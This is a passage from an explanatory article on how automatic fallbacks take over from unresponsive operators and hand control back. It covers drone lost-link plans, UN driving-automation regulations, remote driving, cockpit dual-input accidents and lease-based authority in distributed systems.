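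By the early 2020s, the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. These saves are easier to verify than Joe Casey's disputed one, because an aircraft two seconds from the point of no return would almost certainly have crashed without intervention. But intervening at the last moment works only where a brief manoeuvre removes the danger. If both pilots of an airliner collapsed in cruise, a system that waited until a crash was imminent would take over too late to reach an airport.

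### Drones that lose their control link

A drone can receive nothing even when its operator is alert and trying to respond, so its fallback for a lost link has to be on board before take-off. Links often drop out briefly, so a drone usually waits a short time before it starts one of four plans.

- **Continue the mission.** This keeps the drone where everyone expects it to be, but nobody can change the route if something gets in the way.
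- **Loiter.** The drone circles or hovers while the operator tries to reconnect. This works only as long as the fuel or battery lasts, so it needs a second plan to follow it.
- **Return.** Many small drones climb to a set height and fly back to their starting point. The height must clear every obstacle on the way.
- **Land at once.** This suits a small drone over an empty field, but not one over a motorway.

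Returning may need more energy than the outward flight did. For example, a drone with a 30-minute battery and an airspeed of 15 metres per second covers 14.4 kilometres in its first 12 minutes with a tailwind of 5 metres per second. If it then turns back, it makes only 10 metres per second over the ground and needs 24 minutes to get home, so the battery runs out 6 minutes before it arrives. The onboard computer therefore has to keep checking whether the drone can still return, and switch to a nearer landing place before a return becomes impossible.

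A lost-link plan can also fail because of a software fault. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight from Maryland, lost its link and did not return as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. A plan also cannot help a drone that has lost power. In 2006, a US border patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its engine stopped while control was being moved between consoles.

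Air traffic control needs to know a drone's lost-link plan in advance because neither controllers nor the operator can direct the drone once the link is lost. If controllers know that the drone will climb to 5,000 feet and fly straight to a holding point, they can keep other aircraft away from that path rather than having to clear the airspace in every direction. A dedicated transponder code, 7400, identifies a drone that has lost its link but does not indicate its planned route.

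### What air traffic controllers need

Controllers also have difficulty predicting where a crewed aircraft will go when it flies itself in an emergency. If an aircraft's radio fails, its pilot follows a standard procedure that controllers know. IFATCA points out that no international procedure exists for automatic emergency systems, so each manufacturer decides what its system will do. Procedures for an emergency descent also differ by region. In European airspace, a pilot should turn away from the route before descending. Over the North Atlantic, a pilot should descend midway between two parallel tracks, and a system that made a fixed 90-degree turn there could carry the aircraft across the neighbouring track.

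IFATCA supports these systems because they are likely to save lives, but it wants controllers to get as much warning as a human crew would give. Autoland pauses for only 25 seconds before it begins to turn the aircraft, which travels 1.7 nautical miles in that time at 250 knots. Many controllers do not monitor the emergency frequency, and some cannot, so they may miss the later broadcasts.

SOLO, an Airbus-led European research project on single-pilot airliners, has tested a longer pause. In its simulations, an aircraft whose pilot became incapacitated in cruise kept to the expected route for seven minutes, or three if it was already near its destination, before following its own plan. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers more than 50 nautical miles in seven minutes. The longer pause gives controllers far more time but may delay help for the pilot. Controllers' representatives on the project's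 advisory board favoured whichever route got the aircraft down fastest.

The project's partners also differed on when to stop other landings. Germany's air traffic control company tried closing the runway when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and a Spanish research centre suggested 50. If the aircraft averages 200 knots, the runway is closed to other landings for 7.5 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second. Some margin is necessary because nobody can yet guarantee that such an aircraft will detect an obstacle on the runway and go around.

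The project has not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear of one whose automatic system selects its path. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be held responsible for a near miss caused by a system they were not trained to expect. In the meantime, it advises them to clear a safe area around the aircraft and not to expect it to follow instructions.

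## Handing control to an automatic system in road vehicles

Unlike an aeroplane, a car can simply stop, so its automatic fallback has much less to do than Garmin's Autoland and can finish in less than 20 seconds. The difficulty is that a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle to vehicles approaching from behind at full speed.

The right way to handle an unresponsive driver depends on whether the person or the system was driving. In a Level 2 car (on the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5), the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In a Level 3 car, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within the area and conditions it was designed for.

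| Level | The driver's job | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watch the road all the time | The car gives stronger and stronger warnings, then stops |
| 3 | Be ready to take over | The car keeps driving while it prompts the driver, then stops |
| 4 | None | The car stops by itself, and a person deals with it afterwards |

### Checking that a driver is available

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a detailed rule for Level 3 cars when the driver does not respond. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

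The system has to keep checking that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must issue a transition demand. While the driver stays in the seat, it must detect at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it detects fewer than two, it warns the driver immediately, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

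Requiring two signs makes it less likely that a single misleading one will hide a collapse, as the weight of the driver's legs probably did at Waterfall. But if a driver collapses just after giving both signs, 30 seconds could pass before the warning, another 15 before the transition demand, and at least 10 more before the car begins its final stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres. A better system could react sooner, since the Regulation allows a system to treat the driver as unavailable at any time, for example when it detects closed eyes.

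### The transition demand and the wait

Conditions on the road or in the car may also trigger a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

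The demand starts with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. Within 4 seconds the demand must intensify and include a physical warning, such as a vibrating seat. It then stays at that level until it ends. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down but should not normally stop.

If the driver does not respond, the car begins what Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover demand starts, but may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in most experiments, though some drivers in simulators have needed more than 25 seconds.

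The system can wait 10 seconds for the driver to respond because it can still drive the car in the meantime. The wait gives the driver time to look up and understand the traffic. If a stationary lorry appears ahead during that time, the car must brake for it without waiting for the driver. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle. The wait is harder to justify when a failure triggers the demand to take over, because the system may then be less able to cope with a new danger.

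### The stop

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may briefly brake harder to alert the driver with a jolt, or if it has a severe failure. The hazard lights come on as the manoeuvre begins.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when it issues a transition demand. In 10 seconds it covers 361 metres. If it then brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared, it needs another

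36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

and 9 seconds to stop. It comes to rest 524 metres beyond the point where the demand began, so it must issue the demand for a motorway exit at least that far ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough. Braking half as hard from 130 km/h would be easier on the traffic behind but would add another 163 metres.

During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It normally waits 3 seconds before starting a lane change, and the indicators replace the hazard lights until the change is complete. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The Regulation raises this limit to 3.7 during a minimum risk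 manoeuvre, which allows somewhat more disturbance to other drivers if it helps to get the car out of the traffic.

### How the driver can still take over

The driver can take back control at any point during the demand or the stop by holding the steering wheel and either steering or using the pedals. The driver can also take hold of the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors, and the car uses its sensors to check this. A third way is to use the off switch, which must have protection against accidental use. The car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

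Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel starts a transition demand but does not switch the system off. This matters if a driver collapses onto the accelerator, as the first officer in the 2004 study of airline incapacitations pushed a rudder pedal during a seizure. The car may also reduce or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

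These checks go further than Autoland's single disconnect button, but a driver can still pass them without understanding the traffic.

### Warnings in a car that the driver must supervise

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2 systems. These systems cannot handle every situation, so the driver has to supervise them continuously. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its driver had looked away for a long time, leaving it unsupervised.

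The car monitors the driver's hands and eyes. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. The table gives the latest times for each step at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. A manufacturer may make the sequence faster or skip steps.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, but eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
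| The car asks the driver to look up or take the wheel | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| The request becomes more insistent, with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| The car tells the driver to take control without assistance | 13 s | – | – |
| The car starts to stop by itself | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a driver could travel 650 metres without looking at the road before the car begins to stop. The stop uses a function from an older UN regulation. A system that can change lanes by itself or after the driver confirms must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during a stop on a motorway, where this is possible and safe. The manufacturer must ensure that a driver who causes more than one of these stops cannot switch the system on again until the car is restarted.

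Regulation 171 sets the longest time the car may wait for the driver to respond before it stops, whereas Regulation 157 sets the shortest. This difference makes sense because the human is still driving a Level 2 car, so every extra second without supervision adds to the danger. In a Level 3 car, the system is driving, so a longer wait is less dangerous, and starting the stop too early could leave the car at a standstill in traffic when its driver was about to respond.

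Regulation 171 also uses management by consent for some manoeuvres. If the car proposes a lane change that needs the driver's confirmation and the driver doesn't respond, the car must stay in its lane. Treating silence as refusal is safe here because the car can usually continue as it was.

The monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention, but it cannot directly detect that a driver's mind is elsewhere, a limit noted in the Regulation. Someone who stares at the road while thinking about work could go without a warning for a long time. The 2024 text also left space for rules on hands-off driving to be added later. According to the Council of the EU, both Regulations were on a list of possible amendments for a UN meeting in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

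### Rules for vehicles with no driver

A Level 4 vehicle has no driver to prompt, so it stops if it cannot continue. A remote operator can then send it guidance or, in some designs, drive it.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists the version that countries can use to approve vehicles as Regulation 185. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring them in service. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

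The effect of the UN rules on automated driving will vary by country. Under one international agreement, countries accept vehicles that another member has approved. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a different agreement, which has no such arrangement. American manufacturers assess the safety of their own vehicles and publish voluntary reports (Kröger and Brettin, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). China is drafting mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that set more detailed technical requirements than the UN text and require more user training (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026).

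A vehicle approved under an international rule may also not count as self-driving in a particular country. In Great Britain, the government keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car approved under Regulation 157 should qualify if its system is meant for use in the United Kingdom. The agency still reviews each case, including whether the manufacturer has enough evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules.

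### Whether stopping is safe

All three kinds of system end by stopping the car. The UK Government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), written when Level 3 systems were still limited to 60 km/h, warned that a car stopping in its lane is a risk to vehicles approaching from behind. It treated the minimum risk manoeuvre as a last resort and proposed a legal duty for drivers to respond to a transition demand. This duty would give a driver who is watching a film a good reason to respond, but an unconscious driver would be unable to comply.

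The risk increases quickly with speed. Suppose a driver coming up behind a stationary car takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 76 metres to stop at 60 km/h and about 253 metres at 130 km/h. Around a bend or in heavy rain, the driver may not see the car from that far away. At 60 km/h on a motorway, the surrounding traffic is also likely to be slow, so a stop in the lane is less surprising.

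Moving to the hard shoulder avoids much of this danger, which is a good reason to require faster cars to change lanes. But the road may have no hard shoulder, the next lane may be full, or the failure that caused the stop may have affected the steering or the sensors.

If the driver has collapsed but the system is working perfectly, it might be safer to drive on to the next exit or lay-by. Regulation 157 leaves some room for this, because it sets no general maximum for the wait and requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest. But if the system issued the demand because it was nearing the limits of what it could handle, it may have only a few hundred metres left. Driving on can also delay medical help, although an ambulance may reach a car in a lay-by more easily than one in the middle lane.

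### When a remote driver loses the link

A fallback is hardest to design for a car that a person drives from a control centre over a mobile network. If the link fails, the car has to operate without the driver, as a drone does without its pilot. It may have no automation that can drive, so many designs make it brake to a stop immediately.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated how a remotely driven car that brakes after losing its link affects the car behind, in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*. They took about 186,000 starting positions from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. In each simulation, the car in front lost its link and braked at either 3.41 metres per second squared, which they considered realistic for a human driver in an emergency, or half that rate. The ranges in the table come from two models of how the driver behind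 brakes.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Following distance and reaction time explain the steep rise. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second avoids a collision only if the time gap between them is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2 seconds to react must be at least 28 metres behind, and many drivers follow more closely than that in towns. Drivers behind also can't see that the car in front has lost its connection, so they have no reason to expect it to brake.

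The percentages do not measure how often such crashes would happen on real roads, because many of the starting positions are successive moments from the same pair of cars, and the simulation does not account for how often links fail or how often another car is close behind. The simulated drivers also had no automatic emergency braking, which could prevent many of the collisions. Even so, the results are enough to reject the assumption that a car is safe once it starts to brake.

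They also raise a question about Level 3 cars, which may brake slightly harder, at up to 4 metres per second squared, during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The comparison is imperfect because a Level 3 car that still works can take account of surrounding traffic and brake more gently, and because cars are spaced differently on a motorway than on a city street.

Gentler braking helps the driver behind, but the remotely driven car travels further with nobody steering and may leave its lane or hit something. Researchers in Munich have proposed showing the remote driver the path the car would follow if the link failed, so that the driver can keep that path clear. This reduces the danger ahead, but someone could still step into the path after the link fails, and the driver behind still gets no warning.

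Ordinary driver assistance is a poor substitute for a driver who has lost contact with the car. Lane keeping and cruise control need a person to supervise them. Automatic emergency braking reacts to an imminent collision but cannot find a safe place to stop.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe how the same problem could affect a Level 4 vehicle. The vehicle reaches roadworks that it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who starts to guide it through. The link fails halfway, leaving the vehicle without the operator's help in roadworks that its own system cannot handle. It might hit a worker or stop abruptly in front of another car.

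They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can complete a minimum risk manoeuvre without the link, using a system built for that purpose. The vehicle's safety would then no longer depend on a perfect mobile connection, which nobody can guarantee. The drawback is that remote operators could help in fewer places. An operator could guide a vehicle through roadworks, for example, only if the vehicle could already find a safe place to stop among the cones by itself. The authors, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, accept that such a system would amount to Level 4 automation, even though companies often present remote driving as a way around the difficulties of Level 4.

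Germany's rules for remote driving, published in July 2025, require a function that can carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre but do not specify in detail how it should work. The simulation gives regulators good reason to ask for more than braking in a straight line, at least in traffic. With so little detail in the rules, a manufacturer might argue that such braking is enough.

### Leaving the place where the car has stopped

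Once a Level 3 car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver must restart the car before using the system again, which prevents a half-awake driver from simply switching the automation back on. The car does not move again unless someone drives it, so if the driver is unconscious, it stays where it is until help arrives.

When a vehicle with no driver on board stops, a remote operator may have to decide what it does next. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for stopping, including sensor faults, sudden ice, roadworks and interference by passengers. The reason affects what the operator can do. A vehicle that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one with a failed power supply needs a repair.

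EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to move again after stopping only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. They do not cover what to do if the cause remains, or if the vehicle has lost only a backup component and could still drive. In Germany, the operator can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, whereas in Switzerland only a driver who is physically present may move the vehicle if the automated system cannot.

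The operator can leave the vehicle where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it move slowly to a better place. There is a strong reason to move a vehicle that has stopped in a motorway lane, but the link could fail during the move, a faulty vehicle could swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. If the vehicle is on the hard shoulder, leaving it there may be best even if it could drive again, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. Speeds are lower in towns, so the operator usually has more time to decide.

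The operator making this judgement may be looking after several vehicles and may have had nothing to do for hours. Most of their information comes from the stopped vehicle's own sensors, which may be the part that failed. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons for stopping in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, a method that cannot show how often operators would make mistakes. Kröger and Brettin also warn that an operator may have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

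The operator may also fail to respond. An international standard that Kröger and Brettin cite requires a person to be involved before a vehicle resumes its journey, so if nobody answers its call, the vehicle stays where it is. This does little harm on a wide hard shoulder, but in a motorway lane the danger continues for as long as the vehicle is stopped.

They suggest that vehicles might have to avoid places where a minimum risk manoeuvre could not end in an acceptable position. As in the proposal for remote driving, the fallback would then determine where a vehicle may go. This could rule out some roads that the vehicle can drive well, such as a long tunnel with no hard shoulder.

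## Preventing two controllers from acting at once

Passing control to someone else is simplest when the first operator remains unresponsive, but often the operator starts responding again or was never fully unresponsive. A driver who was only slow may grab the wheel just as the car begins to stop, and a pilot who has frozen may still be gripping the controls when a colleague takes over.

In May 2010, the captain of an Air India Express Boeing 737 flying from Dubai to Pune left the cockpit, and the co-pilot put the aircraft into a steep dive and panicked, according to The National's *Panicking co-pilot put Air India Express jet into steep dive*. iDNES.cz's *Zmatený pilot poslal letadlo k zemi. Propadlo se 'střemhlav' o 2000 metrů* reports that the co-pilot had pushed the control column forward by mistake while adjusting the seat, and was too frightened to get up and open the door. By the time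 the captain got in with the emergency code, the aircraft had lost about 650 metres. It lost another 1,520 metres, more than twice as much, while the captain wrestled for the column with the co-pilot, who could not let go.

### Saying who has control

Airlines try to prevent two pilots from flying at once with a fixed exchange of words. The pilot who is flying says "you have control", and the colleague takes the controls and answers "I have control". American flight training adds a third step, in which the first pilot repeats the words and checks that the other is flying. The first pilot holds on until the answer comes. Both pilots briefly have their hands on the controls, but this is safer than a gap in which each believes the other is flying.

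A pilot who needs to take over says "I have control", and the other pilot should let go and reply "you have control". The takeover does not depend on the reply, since an unconscious pilot can't give one, but the reply is the only spoken evidence that the other pilot has let go. Without it, the pilot taking over has to assume that the other may still be leaning on the controls. Cabin crew may have to slide the unresponsive pilot's seat back and secure them with the harness.

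Improvised words are much less reliable than a standard phrase such as "I have control". AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, stalled over the Java Sea in December 2014, and all 162 people on board died. Indonesian investigators reported that the captain repeatedly told the co-pilot to "pull down". Lowering the nose requires pushing the stick, but the co-pilot kept pulling while the captain pushed on the other stick. By saying "I have control", the captain would at least have told the co-pilot to let go.

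### What the other pilot can see and feel

On most Boeing airliners, a mechanical link joins the two control columns. If one pilot pulls, the other column moves too, and a pilot who resists feels the other pilot's force. Enough opposing force can separate the link, so a jam on one side does not disable both.

Airbus airliners since the A320 have a small sidestick beside each pilot, with no link between them. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs together and cap the total at what one stick could command alone. If one pilot pulls back by 80% of the stick's full range and the other pushes forward by 60%, the aircraft receives a 20% pull, which neither pilot asked for. If both push forward by 70%, it receives a full 100% push, so two pilots making the same sensible correction can overcorrect.

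When both pilots move their sticks appreciably at the same time, lights flash in front of them and a synthetic voice announces "dual input". More urgent warnings can override the voice, so the crew may not hear it when they are in the most trouble.

To take sole control, a pilot presses and holds a button on the stick, which cancels the other stick's input. An automated voice announces "priority left" or "priority right", and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press has control. After about 40 seconds of continuous pressing, the other stick stays off after the pilot lets go, which helps if a colleague has collapsed onto it. Either pilot can switch it back on by briefly pressing their button.

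Some newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500 business jet, have sidesticks with motors that make each one follow the other.

| | Linked columns | Separate sidesticks | Sidesticks linked by motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot moves the control | The other column moves too | The other stick stays still | The other stick moves too |
| What the colleague can see | A large column moving in front of them | A small hand movement on the far side of the cockpit | Their own stick moving |
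| The pilots oppose each other | Each feels the other's force | Neither feels anything, but a light and a voice warn them | Each feels resistance |
| One pilot refuses to let go | The pilots have to struggle | The colleague can hold the priority button | Depends on the design |

Linked columns let each pilot feel what the other is doing, but they don't establish which pilot should fly. The Air India Express captain could feel the co-pilot's grip. On an Airbus, the captain could have pressed a button to cancel the co-pilot's stick input, but only until the co-pilot pressed the matching button on the other stick.

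### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone.

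According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the co-pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority with the button about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The co-pilot on the right took priority back almost immediately, without announcing it, and continued to fly. When the captain returned seconds later, the cockpit layout did not make it obvious who was flying or what that person was doing with the stick. About 40 seconds before the end of the recording, both sticks were moving at once, and the co-pilot on the right told the other to take the controls.

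One pilot's inputs, not double control, caused the stall, and the BEA found that the crew never recognised it. But because of the confusion over control, the crew lost one of their few chances to change what the aircraft was doing. The spoken rule requires both pilots to agree on who is flying, whereas the button lets either pilot reverse a takeover without saying anything.

Critics of the Airbus design argue that linked controls would have let the pilot on the left feel the other pilot pulling back. This is plausible, particularly at night, when a small stick on the far side of the cockpit is hard to see. But a pilot who feels the movement may not understand it. Four months earlier, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407, a turboprop with linked columns, pulled back in response to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York. The first officer's column moved as well, but she did not correct him,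 and 50 people died.

### A crew fighting the autopilot

The second controller may also be an automatic system that was never disengaged. China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after its co-pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. According to the Japanese investigators' report, the co-pilot pushed the control column forward to continue the landing while the autopilot was commanding a climb.

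The pilot and the autopilot were moving different surfaces. The pilot's column moved the elevators, the hinged flaps on the tail, and pushed the nose down. The autopilot countered by tilting the whole horizontal tail from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in the nose-up direction in about 20 seconds. The two forces roughly cancelled each other, so the aircraft kept descending and there was little sign of the conflict in its path.

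Then the captain took over. The autopilot was off by this time, but the earlier conflict had left the tail close to its nose-up limit, and the captain did not know this. When engine power rose, the nose pitched up to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

A firm push on the column would have disconnected most autopilots, but not the one on this aircraft in this mode. The year before, Airbus had offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled with a force of about 15 kilograms, but the airline had not yet installed it. A similar conflict had occurred before Nagoya, in 1991, when the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 worked against the autopilot near Moscow. The aircraft went through a series of steep climbs and stalls before the crew recovered.

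Letting a pilot override the automation by pushing hard on the controls works well when the crew is healthy. But a collapsed pilot's body slumped over the column can easily exert 15 kilograms, and the automation would then return control to someone unconscious. A fallback that started because nobody responded should return control only after an action that a limp body is unlikely to perform, such as pressing a particular button. UN Regulation No. 157 applies the same idea to a car's pedals.

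### A clean handover of the wrong settings

In April 2006, only one person was flying a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection used this uncrewed aircraft to watch the border. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. When the pilot's console locked up, the pilot moved control to the other one, and the handover itself worked as designed.

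Each console had a lever that adjusted the camera's iris when the console was running the camera and controlled the engine when the console was flying the aircraft. When the lever controlled the engine, one of its positions cut off the fuel. According to the NTSB, the lever on the second console was in that position when the pilot switched over, so the engine stopped.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why, and shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan. The plan called for a climb, which was impossible without an engine. The aircraft sank out of radio range and crashed, but nobody was hurt.

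A checklist required the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before switching, but the pilot was in a hurry and did not follow it. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence the agency had required when it approved this pilot. A checklist is a weak safeguard in this situation because consoles lock up without warning, and a pilot who has just lost one is likely to be in a hurry.

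Engineers in factories handle the same problem with a method called bumpless transfer. Before the switch, the standby controller copies the active controller's current output, so its first command changes nothing. A drone console could similarly keep the engine at its present setting until the pilot moves the new lever to match. Blocking the transfer when the levers are in different positions would be worse, because it could leave the pilot with a dead console.

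### Leases and numbered authority

Computer scientists have worked on a very similar problem for decades. Large computer systems often need exactly one machine to be in charge of a task, such as writing to a file, and another to replace it if it fails. But a machine that has stopped answering may be slow rather than dead, for instance because its network is congested or its software has paused. If a replacement starts work and the first machine then resumes, both will act as the one in charge.

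*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes granting authority for a limited time. The holder must renew this lease before it expires, and must stop acting if it cannot. A holder that goes silent therefore loses its authority without anyone having to contact it.

The lease alone is not quite enough. A machine may check its clock, find that its lease is still valid, then pause for ten seconds and send a command after the lease has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains the usual remedy, which is to attach a number to each lease. The full procedure has four steps.

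1. A coordinator gives one controller a lease with a number and an expiry time.
2. The controller renews the lease regularly and attaches the number to every command.
3. If the renewals stop, the coordinator waits until the lease has certainly expired, and then gives the next controller a lease with a higher number.
4. The device that carries out the commands remembers the highest number it has seen and refuses any command with a lower one.

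Suppose two computers, A and B, can control a valve. Each lease lasts 10 seconds, and the holder renews it every 5. The coordinator waits 1 extra second in case the clocks differ.

| Time | Event | Highest number known to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A receives lease 7 and registers the number with the valve | 7 |
| 5 s | A renews the lease, which now lasts until 15 s | 7 |
| 6 s | A decides to open the valve, but pauses before sending the command | 7 |
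| 15 s | A's lease expires | 7 |
| 16 s | B receives lease 8 and registers the new number with the valve | 8 |
| 17 s | B closes the valve | 8 |
| 20 s | A wakes up and sends "open" with number 7, and the valve refuses | 8 |

B registers its number before doing anything else so that the valve stops accepting A's commands. If A had resumed at 16.5 seconds and B had not yet registered lease 8 with the valve, the valve would have accepted A's command. B could then have acted on wrong information about whether the valve was open. B should also read the valve's position after registering, to avoid repeating the mistake at Nogales.

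This safety measure left the valve with no controller from the 6th second to the 16th. With these settings, such a gap can last from 6 to 11 seconds, depending on when A fails between renewals. A shorter lease reduces the gap but takes authority from more machines that have only paused briefly. Setting a waiting time for a person involves the same trade-off.

The coordinator could fail too, so a group of three or five computers usually does its job, deciding by majority. The valve also has to keep its number through a power cut, because if the number reset to zero, the valve would accept old commands again.

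### Late replies

Numbers also help when a person answers a prompt too late. Suppose a system prompts the operator to decide whether to restart a pump, gets no answer, and prompts the backup operator, who refuses. The first operator then presses "yes". If the system accepts the latest answer, the pump starts against the backup's decision. The system can prevent this by giving each request its own number and closing the request once somebody answers it, so that the late "yes" has no effect. The screen should show the first operator that the "yes" had no effect and who refused, because otherwise that operator will reasonably believe the pump is running.

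A command can also arrive late from someone who is still in charge. A remote operator might tell a stopped vehicle to pull out into a gap in traffic, but if the message takes four seconds to arrive, the gap may have closed. The command's number would still be valid, so the vehicle would obey. Each command therefore also needs an expiry time, or the vehicle has to check that the action is still safe.

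### Where the comparison with people fails

A cockpit has no equivalent of the coordinator that decides who receives the next lease. The most recent press of the Airbus priority button wins, somewhat as a higher number does in the leasing scheme, but either pilot can press the button at any time. On Air France 447, priority passed from one pilot to the other and back within seconds.

A computer also handles a refusal without trouble, stopping when it receives notice that its lease has expired. A person whose stick does nothing may think it has broken and push harder, or start looking for a fault. The red arrow on an Airbus shows that the stick has been disabled, but a frightened pilot may not look at the arrow.

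A person cannot copy their understanding of a situation to someone else as exactly as computers can copy their settings to each other. The captain at Nagoya received full control of the aircraft instantly, but he had only seconds to find out what the autopilot had done to the tail.

A late command from a person may be the right one. A computer that resumes after a pause has old information, so refusing its command is nearly always correct, but a driver who looks up late may have seen a child whom the car's sensors missed. A system that ignored the driver completely would lose that information, so people usually need a quick way to take back control, or at least to stop the machine.

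### When the first operator may take control back

How easily an operator can take back control should depend on why they lost it. If the system took over after a single missed prompt, it may well have made a mistake, and the operator should be able to correct it at once. If a pilot has just had a seizure, a colleague should keep control even if the pilot says they feel fine. The Lufthansa first officer who had a seizure over Spain in 2024 opened the cockpit door while still visibly ill, so the ability to perform a simple action is weak evidence of fitness.

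The table extends the earlier cockpit detector example to show how weak a button press is as evidence that a pilot is fit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a takeover 90% of fit pilots press a button to take control back, and 5% of unfit pilots press it by accident or in confusion. Of those who press it, 95% of the fit pilots and 10% of the unfit ones can read back the altitude correctly.

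| Prompts missed before the takeover | Chance that the pilot is unfit | After pressing the button | After also reading back the altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Two | 98% | 71% | 21% |

After one missed prompt, pressing the button is enough. After two, a pilot who presses it is still more likely to be unfit than fit, so a short test is worth the few seconds it takes. This again overstates the difference between one missed prompt and two, because missed prompts are not really independent. Even so, the stronger the evidence that led to the takeover, the more the operator should have to do to reverse it.

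Testing the operator before returning control makes sense only if the fallback can safely continue during the test. Garmin's Autoland lets a pilot cancel with one press and no test, which is reasonable because the system cannot see an obstacle on the runway. If the automation may be about to cause a crash, even a confused human may be the better choice.

An automatic system that is swerving around an obstacle should normally finish the maneuver before handing control to a person, because taking over mid-swerve would be especially difficult. At Nagoya, the autopilot's settings still affected the aircraft after the autopilot was off, so a system handing back control should first return hidden settings to neutral or, if there is no time, tell the person about them.

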